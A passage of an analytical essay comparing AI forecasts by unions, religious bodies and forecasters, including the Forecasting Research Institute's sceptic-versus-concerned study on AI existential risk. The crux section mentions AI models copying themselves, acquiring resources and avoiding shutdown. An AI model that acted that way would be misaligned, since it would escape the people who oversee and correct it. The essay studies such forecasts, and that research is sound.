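| Office and Professional Employees International Union | **None reported** | None reported | Unions should unite against data-centre construction |

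Union members' jobs predict these positions fairly well. Electricians build data centres, and office staff do much of the work that the computers inside might take over. Mills Rodrigo thinks this division explains why labour leaders have been reluctant to join public opposition to data centres. The teachers' union is harder to classify. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled a bill to pause data centre construction nationally, but she does not support a pause.

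A union's official position may not reflect its members' views. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reports that some union leaders who embrace AI face resistance from ordinary members.

Some union publications give only practical advice. *Resources on tech and work for unions and other advocates* lists a toolkit from Britain's Trades Union Congress that helps union representatives plan a response to generative AI. Such advice doesn't require an estimate of how many jobs will disappear.

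### Numbers borrowed from AI companies

When labour-side writers do quote large numbers, they sometimes take them from the AI industry. Conor Lynch's *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, published in *In These Times*, a left-wing magazine that covers the labour movement, uses three scenarios from Anthropic. In the most extreme, economic growth reaches 15% a year, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, and workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

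Lynch treats these figures mainly as a sales pitch. Anthropic's filing for its share offering implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based largely on what knowledge workers earn. Lynch argues that AI companies need something close to the extreme scenario to satisfy their investors, but thinks a financial crash is much more likely. A reader who collected only the numbers from the article would misjudge Lynch's forecast, because they include a very large job-loss number that Lynch doesn't expect to come true.

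Labour campaigners who repeat such figures, or the Sanders total that an OpenAI model helped to produce, may help AI companies advertise their products. The research institute Data & Society (2026) describes claims about AI-driven job displacement as part of a "smokescreen of tech hype cycles".

### Why labour politics can push either way

A forecast of large job losses helps a union that wants a shorter working week or a stronger safety net, because it makes the need look urgent. It can also frighten people into joining. But it may weaken the union in negotiations with an employer, because if both sides accept that the jobs will disappear, little remains to discuss except severance pay and retraining. An opinion piece in Common Dreams criticises this traditional "effects bargaining" and argues that workers should negotiate over how employers introduce AI in the first place.

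A forecast that AI will have small effects supports that demand. If AI can't yet replace most workers, a manager who announces layoffs is making a choice that a union can contest. But a forecast of very small effects would make it harder for the union to explain why its members need protection from AI.

One prediction is that labour-aligned bodies will say employers' decisions matter more than the technology, whatever number they forecast. This is more useful than expecting unions to exaggerate, because someone who expects that can explain a low forecast afterwards as easily as a high one. The Senate staff blame "oligarchs", Bivens and Zipperer blame employers' power, and the Roosevelt Institute's *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* (2024) blames weak workplace protections and workers' lack of power. The building unions fit the prediction less well, because technology companies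 are giving their members work. Since these examples suggested the prediction, researchers would need to test it on other documents.

The proposed remedies vary much less than the forecasts. Shuler sees AI as the gravest threat in a lifetime, while the Economic Policy Institute's economists are barely alarmed. Yet the institute and the AFL-CIO's technology arm were among the partners in a November 2026 series. The institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of that series, recommends the PRO Act, a bill to make it easier to form unions that Congress was already debating before ChatGPT existed.

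## Religious bodies on the dangers of AI

Church leaders share the unions' worry about work, but their texts on AI contain far more moral teaching than forecasting. Two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note of 117 paragraphs, with Pope Francis's approval. The note gives no probability or date for any future event.

The note's passage on work mixes three kinds of statement. The claim that AI is "currently eliminating the need for some jobs" is a description, which labour data could confirm or refute. The claim that human labour "may lose its value in the economic realm" as AI grows more powerful is a hedged prediction. The claim that AI "should assist, not replace, human judgment" is a moral judgement, which no future event could prove false.

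In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution titled *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. In May 2025 two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent President Trump an open letter, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute.

| Text | Moral judgement | Claim about what AI is or does | Claim about the future |
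|---|---|---|---|
| Vatican note | "AI should assist, not replace, human judgment" | AI has "not the ability to think" | "polarization and conflict will only grow" |
| Southern Baptist Convention resolution | People "bear the moral responsibility" for AI | Tools "shape us in subtle, yet meaningful ways" | AI "can be harnessed for human flourishing" |
| Letter to Trump | Victory in the AI race "must not be a victory at any cost" | "the greatest scientific breakthrough since the Industrial Revolution" | AI "will cause mass unemployment" (Bill Gates's prediction) |

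### "Not the ability to think"

*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's note on AI, has 117 paragraphs, 29 of which discuss what intelligence is and how AI differs from human intelligence. Most of the rest apply moral teaching to particular uses of AI, such as in medicine, schools and weapons.

The Vatican's claim that AI can't think is about the nature of AI, though a reader could easily mistake it for a sceptic's forecast that AI progress will soon stall. A footnote adds that even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". The Vatican also holds that AI can simulate empathy but can't experience it. No test of what an AI produces could refute these claims, because they concern what lies behind the output. Someone could accept all of them and still expect AI to do most office work by 2030. The Vatican's note also grants that AI's speed and skill in producing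 things like text and images often match or exceed people's.

Other claims are closer to testable. The Vatican says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and researchers could ask people to compare moral advice from an AI and from a priest without knowing which was which. If the AI's advice did as well, the Vatican could reply that good advice is not the same as discernment. Its statement that human thought "eludes programming" is similarly ambiguous. AI's recent solutions to open mathematical problems count against the statement if it means that machines will never match people's creative work, but not if it means that something is missing even when the work is just as good.

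### Where the predictions came from

Most of the Vatican's statements about the future contain "could", "may" or "risk". For example, it says that people's control over AI "may effectively diminish" and that autonomous weapons could set off a destabilising arms race. Like Amodei's warning about unemployment, these statements are almost impossible to prove wrong.

The prediction that polarisation and conflict "will only grow" as deepfakes destroy trust is much firmer, but it gives no measure or date, so nobody could score it. A forecaster could ask, for example, whether fewer adults in 20 named countries will trust the news in 2030 than in 2025. Even then, a fall in trust would not show that deepfakes had caused it.

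The Vatican attributes the idea of existential risk to unnamed "AI researchers". It argues that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely without human control to machines that destroy on a large scale. It thinks this danger deserves serious attention but worries more about malicious people misusing AI, because it believes past atrocities show what people do with power. That view of human nature would lead one to expect misuse of almost any powerful technology. The researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed also named malicious use more often than anything else.

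Some of the Vatican's other evidence comes from the Church itself. To support its claim that digital technology has increased inequality, the note quotes a 2023 speech in which Pope Francis referred to "evidence to date", but it doesn't cite that evidence. The claim may well be true, but a reader can't check it from the note.

Moore and Rodriguez borrowed their predictions more openly. Nearly all the forecasts in their letter are in one of its 12 short paragraphs. There they cite Elon Musk's warnings of massive suffering, Bill Gates's prediction of mass unemployment, and a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI might plausibly end the world. In their own words, the two ministers say only that the world is approaching AGI, and they give no date.

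Borrowed forecasts add little evidence. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to the claim that AI will cause mass unemployment, and that an expert is three times as likely to warn of it if it is true as if it is false. Two independent warnings would change the odds from 1 to

$$1 \times 3 \times 3 = 9,$$

which is a probability of 90%. If the second person is only repeating the first, the odds should stop at 3, or 75%. The ministers' letter shows that they found Musk and Gates credible enough to quote to a president. It is evidence about evangelical opinion and hardly any about AI.

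The evangelical leaders' letter to Trump may not be good evidence of evangelical opinion. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, hosts the letter, and its representatives shared it with journalists, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. The institute would have had little reason to promote a letter from pastors who thought superintelligence was a fantasy. The letter's most specific warning, against "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", also closely matches the institute's own message.

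### Pope Leo and the Industrial Revolution

Pope Leo XIV made AI one of his main subjects soon after his election in May 2025. Perrigo quotes him on the "defense of human dignity, justice and labor" during a "new industrial revolution". A year later, Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter, to AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers.

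This comparison with the Industrial Revolution is an implicit, vague forecast that AI will change work on a similar scale. Moore and Rodriguez make the same comparison, as do free-market writers such as Higgins, who argue from earlier technologies that economies adapt. The history supports both the pope and Higgins. Industrial countries eventually became far richer, but many early factory workers first had decades of long hours, dangerous conditions and low pay. People who agree about that history can still disagree about AI policy, depending on how much weight they give to the first generation of workers.

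*In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, describes the encyclical's launch, where Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke. Church leaders have been meeting technology executives, including some from Google and LinkedIn, for nearly a decade. These contacts give the Vatican better information about AI and give the companies a chance to pass on their own expectations. They don't show that Anthropic influenced the encyclical, but if the Vatican's forecasts came to resemble the industry's, readers shouldn't count the two as independent. The call to "disarm" AI is a demand rather than a forecast, though it assumes that AI is already dangerous or soon will be.

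### Allies and opponents who agree

Moore and Rodriguez are political allies of Trump. Rodriguez spoke at his first inauguration, and Moore served on an evangelical board for his first campaign. In their letter, they adopt the administration's main goal ("We must win") and reject any slowdown. But they also warn of uncontrollable machines, a danger that many on the White House AI team dismissed, Perrigo reports. Their politics are easier to see in their flattery of Trump and their modest remedy, an advisory council, than in their view of the risk.

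Other evangelicals also broke with the administration over the remedy. In June 2025, Logos & Sofia (2025), a coalition of faith leaders, wrote to congressional leaders opposing a provision in Trump's main budget bill that would ban state AI regulation. The National Association of Evangelicals joined the appeal, arguing that states and the federal government both have a role in protecting people from harm. A think tank's political outlook usually predicts its remedy better than its forecast, but here a largely conservative religious group opposed a deregulatory proposal from its own side.

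The Vatican doesn't fit neatly on the left or the right. It complains, as a trade union might, that a few large companies could take most of the gains from AI. It also argues that human worth doesn't depend on ability, and uses an unborn child as one of its examples, which would place it on the right in American politics.

The Vatican and the Southern Baptists agree almost completely on that argument, though they disagree about papal authority. The Baptists, as quoted in Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023), rejected the idea that being human is grounded in "human capabilities rather than in divinely granted ontological status". Both bodies also hold that only people can be morally responsible for what AI does. Both rely on the same verses of Genesis, in which God creates people in his own image, so they did not reach their shared position independently.

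They also agree that AI's effects are hard to predict. The Vatican calls AI's future capabilities "unpredictable", and Lifeway Christian Resources (2026), the Southern Baptists' publisher, warns of consequences that "cannot always be foreseen". This uncertainty is a good reason not to publish numerical forecasts, but the Vatican still predicts that conflict "will only grow".

The Baptists have at times been bolder. In 2019 their policy arm published a statement of principles on AI, which more than 70 faith leaders signed, according to The Baptist Paper. Christianity Today (2019) reported that Russell Moore, who then led the policy arm and had been a prominent critic of Trump, called AI's implications for the future "vast". The statement's final article predicted that AI would far surpass many human abilities, but denied that it would ever have the same worth as a person. The prediction looks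 good so far, but no benchmark could test the denial because it is a matter of doctrine.

### What doctrine changes

Religious doctrine affects how bad an outcome seems more than how likely it seems. The Vatican regards work as "a path to growth, human development and personal fulfillment". Suppose a theologian and an economist both give a 30% chance that by 2050 AI does nearly all paid work and governments support everyone comfortably. The economist might count this as a great success, while the theologian could see it as a serious loss even if nobody was poorer. Many secular people would agree with the theologian, and a forecast of wages or unemployment would not measure that loss.

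Moore and Rodriguez go further and write that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world without the need for work. This is doubtful. In Genesis, Adam tends a garden before the Fall, which supports their claim, but exhausting toil comes afterwards as a punishment.

Doctrine also affects which dangers religious bodies see in AI. The Vatican warns that people may come to treat AI as a substitute for God, and thinks it could be more seductive than older idols because it appears to speak. Economists don't usually list this risk. A church has an institutional interest in the warning, since people who find meaning in a chatbot may stop attending, but the ban on idols is thousands of years older than AI. Doctrine can also remove a concern, because anyone who is certain that AI can't feel anything will not worry about people mistreating it.

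Beliefs about the end of the world could directly affect the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe. The 2023 Baptist resolution recommends "eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace" of AI (quoted in The Pathway, 2023). *Eschatology* is the theology of the end of history. A Christian who believes that people will be alive when Christ returns has a reason to think that AI can't wipe out humanity first, whatever the technical evidence. Another might take powerful AI as a sign that the end is near. But such beliefs don't always lead to complacency. The Vatican teaches that Christ will return and still wants governments to keep humanity from "spiraling into self-destruction".

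### Beyond Christianity

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is the best-known statement on AI shared by several religions. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched it in 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023, and leaders of Buddhist, Hindu and other communities signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. Its principles, which include transparency, inclusion and privacy, are moral requirements rather than forecasts.

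The signatures show that leaders of many faiths accept these principles. But the leaders were endorsing an existing text, and statements they wrote on their own might have differed greatly. The Vatican's main argument against treating machines as persons depends on the belief that God made people in his image. Jewish thinkers share that belief, but Buddhism doesn't base a person's worth on creation by a god, so the argument would not apply there.

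### Surveys of believers

Official statements may not reflect what ordinary believers expect. In a survey of Protestant churchgoers reported by The Baptist Paper, 28% were not concerned about AI's influence on Christianity and 11% were unsure, which leaves about 61% who were concerned. The survey can't show whether religious belief makes people more pessimistic about AI in general, because the question was about the future of their religion rather than jobs or catastrophe, and people who don't go to church can't give a comparable answer.

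A survey comparing believers with non-believers would have to account for age, education and politics. In a hypothetical example, 60% of older people and 30% of younger people expect AI to do more harm than good, and religion has no effect within either age group. If 70% of believers are older, compared with 40% of non-believers, then 51% of believers and 42% of non-believers will expect more harm than good, a nine-point gap due entirely to age.

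### Comparing religious texts with numerical forecasts

A researcher can't place the Vatican's note or the letter to Trump on the same scale as a forecast from LEAP or the Senate staff, because neither contains an original number. Treating a missing number as a low one would wrongly group the Vatican, which fears that human labour may lose its value, with free-market think tanks that consider such fears overblown.

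Researchers can still compare how different bodies rank the dangers. The Vatican, for example, ranks misuse above existential risk. They could also ask the people who write these texts for probabilities. For instance, they could turn the fear that labour will lose its economic value into a question about workers' share of national income in 2040. *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence* (Alford, 2023) reports that the Baptist resolution was meant to guide the denomination's lobbyists as well as its church leaders, so it would be useful to know how likely its writers think the harms are.

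Leaving out religious texts would limit the comparison to people who are comfortable giving probabilities, most of whom are researchers, economists or forecasters. It would also exclude some of the clearest explanations of why a given outcome would be bad.

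## Adversarial collaboration between AI sceptics and the AI-concerned

Probability forecasts show how much people disagree, but not why. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree jointly choose questions or tests that could settle their dispute. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought AI would almost certainly not destroy humanity this century and 11 who thought it easily could. After two months they could describe most of each other's arguments, but the concerned group's median forecast was still more than 150 times the sceptics' median.

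### Where the method comes from

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term, according to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*. In an example from 2001, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed about how people misjudge probabilities, ran experiments together, with a third psychologist, Barbara Mellers, as arbiter. The usual steps are:

1. Each side describes the other's position without caricaturing it.
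2. Both sides agree, before seeing any results, which evidence would move each of them towards the other.
3. They collect that evidence, often with a neutral umpire to enforce the rules.

The second step makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, as Tetlock's political experts did by saying they had been almost right.

Few participants in adversarial collaborations change sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. Asked whether they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of them had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

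Psychologists have also used the method to study ideology. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (2025), scholars with competing hypotheses tested whether people's politics predict how well they update on evidence, using two US studies with 6,181 participants. They could collect their data straight away, but people who disagree about human extinction by 2100 need to find earlier events that both sides would accept as evidence.

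### The 2022 tournament

The institute had already tried debate on a larger scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The economist Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates depend on beliefs about these risks that people rarely state.

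| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, with the largest difference for AI. Four months of discussion did not bring the groups much closer.

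Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the groups made similar forecasts wherever past data were clear, as with global warming. They disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. Different starting assumptions could explain this, because they matter most where evidence is scarce.

Others suspected that the debate had been too shallow. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that they had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts in his discussions. If these critics were right, a longer debate with better-informed people should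 have narrowed the gap.

### Who took part in 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the longer debate, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Risk Analysis* published a journal version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

The researchers chose the 11 sceptics from tournament participants who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned participants, the researchers first sought recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. They then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and found many of them through the effective altruism community.

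The researchers picked people for their disagreement, so the size of the gap doesn't measure disagreement among experts in general. The concerned group's median began at 25%, compared with the 3% that AI experts in the tournament had given for extinction, though the two questions differed slightly. People chosen for unusually high or low answers also tend to give less extreme ones when asked again, even if nobody has persuaded them.

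Open Philanthropy paid for the study, recommended participants and reading, and supplied one of the guest experts. Its researchers were also nominally responsible for judging whether AI had caused a catastrophe. These roles could have tilted the discussion towards the foundation's concern about AI, but the discussion did not win over the superforecasters.

### Eight weeks of argument

Participants posted their forecasts and reasoning on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when written exchanges became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

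The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001%–2% |
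| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4%–55% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six gave the public and political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to discuss regulation. One participant went from 60% to 30% largely for this reason. Only one of the six cited something close to an argument from the debate, having learned that early humans had driven fewer related species to extinction than expected.

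Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the lasting gap:

1. The groups had not engaged enough or did not understand each other.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things in the longer run.
4. They had different worldviews, which affected far more than their opinions about AI.

The evidence counts against the first explanation. The researchers call this evidence "moderate" in their summary but "strong" in their conclusion. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. The sceptics had also read a long series of essays making the case for concern and could question experts from organisations including Google DeepMind, so it would be hard to claim that they had never heard the arguments.

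The sceptics' understanding of the concerned group's position had at least one gap. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the concerned group's list began with the claim that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' account left this claim out.

### How to measure a crux

To test the second explanation, the participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute. The researchers turned the best ideas into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Nearly all the questions were about events before the end of 2030. For each one, participants said how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

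*Value of information* measures how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe probability $p$. They think the crux event has probability $c$, and would revise $p$ to $p_1$ if it happened and to $p_0$ if it did not. Then

$$\text{VOI} = c\,D(p_1, p) + (1-c)\,D(p_0, p),$$

$$\text{where}\quad D(x, p) = x\log_{10}\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\log_{10}\frac{1-x}{1-p}.$$

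The quantity $D(x,p)$ is how much the person expects accuracy to improve when the new forecast $x$ replaces the old forecast $p$, scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. The measure is small if the event would barely change the person's mind, or if the person is already almost sure whether it will happen.

In the researchers' own example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. The risk would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers must average to the starting forecast, and they do:

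$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 1.24\% + 23.76\% = 25\%.$$

If the participant's possible updated forecasts averaged 20%, the participant would already expect to become less worried and should lower the forecast now. The formula gives a value of information of about 0.0127. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would have a value of 0.244 for the same person, so this crux is about 5% as informative. Its value is low because there is an 80% chance that the participant would only move from 25% to 29.7%.

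The median concerned participant's best crux was about that informative. The median sceptic's best crux was 9.5% as informative as learning the answer for certain, but someone who is already nearly certain of the answer has much less to learn from being told it.

*Value of discrimination* measures how much the answer to a crux would reduce the disagreement between two people. If they give a catastrophe probabilities $a$ and $b$, their disagreement is

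$$S(a,b) = (a-b)\,\log_{10}\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}.$$

This is what each would gain in accuracy by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right, added together. The value of discrimination is then today's disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

$$\text{VOD} = S(a,b) - \big[m\,S(a_1,b_1) + (1-m)\,S(a_0,b_0)\big].$$

Here $m$ is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux event, calculated as the geometric mean of their odds. Learning the answer should narrow their disagreement if the result is positive and widen it if the result is negative.

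### The best shared crux

The crux that most narrowed the disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. One or other of its two versions was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

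The researchers illustrate it with a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thinks there is a 15% chance that evaluators will find these abilities and Yael 31.5%, which makes the compromise probability about 22%. The value of discrimination is

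$$0.493 - (0.222 \times 0.696 + 0.778 \times 0.401) \approx 0.026,$$

or about 5% of their present disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into a fall of 1.2 percentage points, but that comes from applying the percentage on the logarithmic scale to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a fall of about 1 point, from 22.7 to 21.7.

If evaluators found the abilities, the gap between Yael and Blake would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more at all. The crux reduces the expected gap only because both think the abilities will probably not appear, in which case Yael would worry less. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance that evaluators would find the abilities.

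Many popular topics were poor cruxes. In both groups, the median participant's forecast would not change if the US economy grew by at least 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required safety tests before companies released AI models. It also would not change if AI became a partisan issue, defined as one party's voters being at least twice as likely as the other's to call it a top priority.

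The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 10%. AI has since solved famous open problems, though these may not meet the question's exact wording. By the participants' own estimates, this should have almost no effect on the dispute, since the median sceptic's forecast was 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it didn't.

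Even a striking event may not settle the disagreement between the two groups. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics' median was 2%. But participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would prove how powerful AI had become, and others thought only well-controlled AI could produce it.

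The forecasts behind these calculations are also shaky. When concerned participants spent ten minutes estimating the risk of existential catastrophe if AI caused two increasingly deadly disasters by 2030, their median was 37%. When they spent an hour on a version of the same question, their median was 17%, which was below their starting forecast. Participants also misjudged what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts that spring because of the political response to AI.

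### Whose change of mind would count

Among the cruxes that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of human extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say that their estimates of the risk had halved.

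| Crux | Value to sceptics | Value to concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become much more worried | 1.15% of a crystal ball | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers become much less worried | 0% | 2.43% |

Learning whether alignment researchers had become less worried would probably increase the disagreement between the groups. In the study's example pair, the concerned participant would lower their forecast from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried, and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. The sceptic's forecast would stay the same either way. Both participants thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so they should expect to disagree more once they learned the answer.

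People may follow their own group's experts out of loyalty, but this could also be good reasoning, since trusted experts who change their minds have probably seen new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, though their study can't separate the two. Either way, each group's opinion depends partly on its own experts, and an argument that convinces one group's experts may never reach the other group.

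### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the researchers asked by what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

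The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in life satisfaction.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The last row, where the groups look almost reconciled, covers both a longer period and a wider set of harms. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final forecast was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms over the same period, it was about five times as high. Extending the period to 1,000 years reduced the ratio to 1.3. In percentage points, however, including the wider harms increased the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer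 period reduced it, to 10.

For policy, the timing of the risk matters as much as its total size. Someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 has little reason to support emergency measures now. Yet several sceptics objected to their label and called even a 1% risk far too high. Someone who reads only "0.12%" could easily think they were unconcerned.

### Different ideas of what usually happens

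The fourth explanation, a difference in worldview, is the hardest to test and fits the participants' comments best. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. They thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and they distrusted arguments with many steps and little evidence. The concerned participants thought humanity would survive only if many things went right, and they compared AI to the arrival of humans, who wiped out large mammals on most continents.

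These starting points can produce opposite forecasts from the same judgements. Suppose a forecaster divides the future into five steps and gives each an even chance of going well. If all five must go badly for humanity to die out, the risk is

$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%.$$

If all five steps must go well for humanity to survive, the risk is 97%. Facts about any single step would not show which description is right.

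Some evidence suggests that the difference extends beyond AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's data to compare forecasts of another catastrophe by 2100 with no obvious connection to AI. The third of respondents who were most worried about AI gave it a 0.14% chance, and the third who were least worried gave it 0.01%. The paper suggests that pessimistic people may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe. It adds that superforecasters regularly find out when they have been too optimistic, while experts on catastrophe may never learn that they have been too pessimistic. But superforecasters get this feedback from short-run questions, in which the world seldom changes much.

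Readers of the institute's summary argued about whether the concerned group's trust in long arguments was a worldview. One wondered if the group trusted such arguments only when they were about AI, which would be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. A third thought the two sides had unequal motives, because AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by going from 0.1% to 2%. That is a plausible reason to suspect the researchers of motivated reasoning, but superforecasters also have reputations to protect, which they earned with methods that work best when change is slow.

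Moral disagreement seems to matter less. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses what prominent optimists and pessimists said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It concludes that they differ mainly in their forecasts and in their ideas of cause and effect, intelligence and control, and says the 2023 study suggests the same. But the analysis covers only the reasons people gave in public, and someone whose politics had influenced a forecast would probably also defend it with claims about technology. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possibility and leave the role of personality and social factors to later research.

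### Scoring the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results AI models achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

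| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so the true ratio is much smaller. The evidence still favours the experts' view of how fast AI was improving.

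The experts' advantage did not carry over to climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so they were more accurate when progress was fast and less accurate when it was slow. Their results may therefore reflect worldview more than skill.

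These scores are little help in deciding whom to believe about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on any long-run risk, so neither the sceptics nor the worried participants can claim to be the better forecasters. But a weak correlation could be hard to detect with 38 questions, many of them about rare events or slow trends. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

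Underestimating AI's abilities is also different from underestimating its danger. The sceptics in the 2023 study thought very powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100, yet put the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand. Faster progress should worry them somewhat, because they were partly counting on having plenty of time, but it doesn't show that AI would try to kill everyone or be able to.

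More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. Most of the cruxes from 2023 will also resolve around then.

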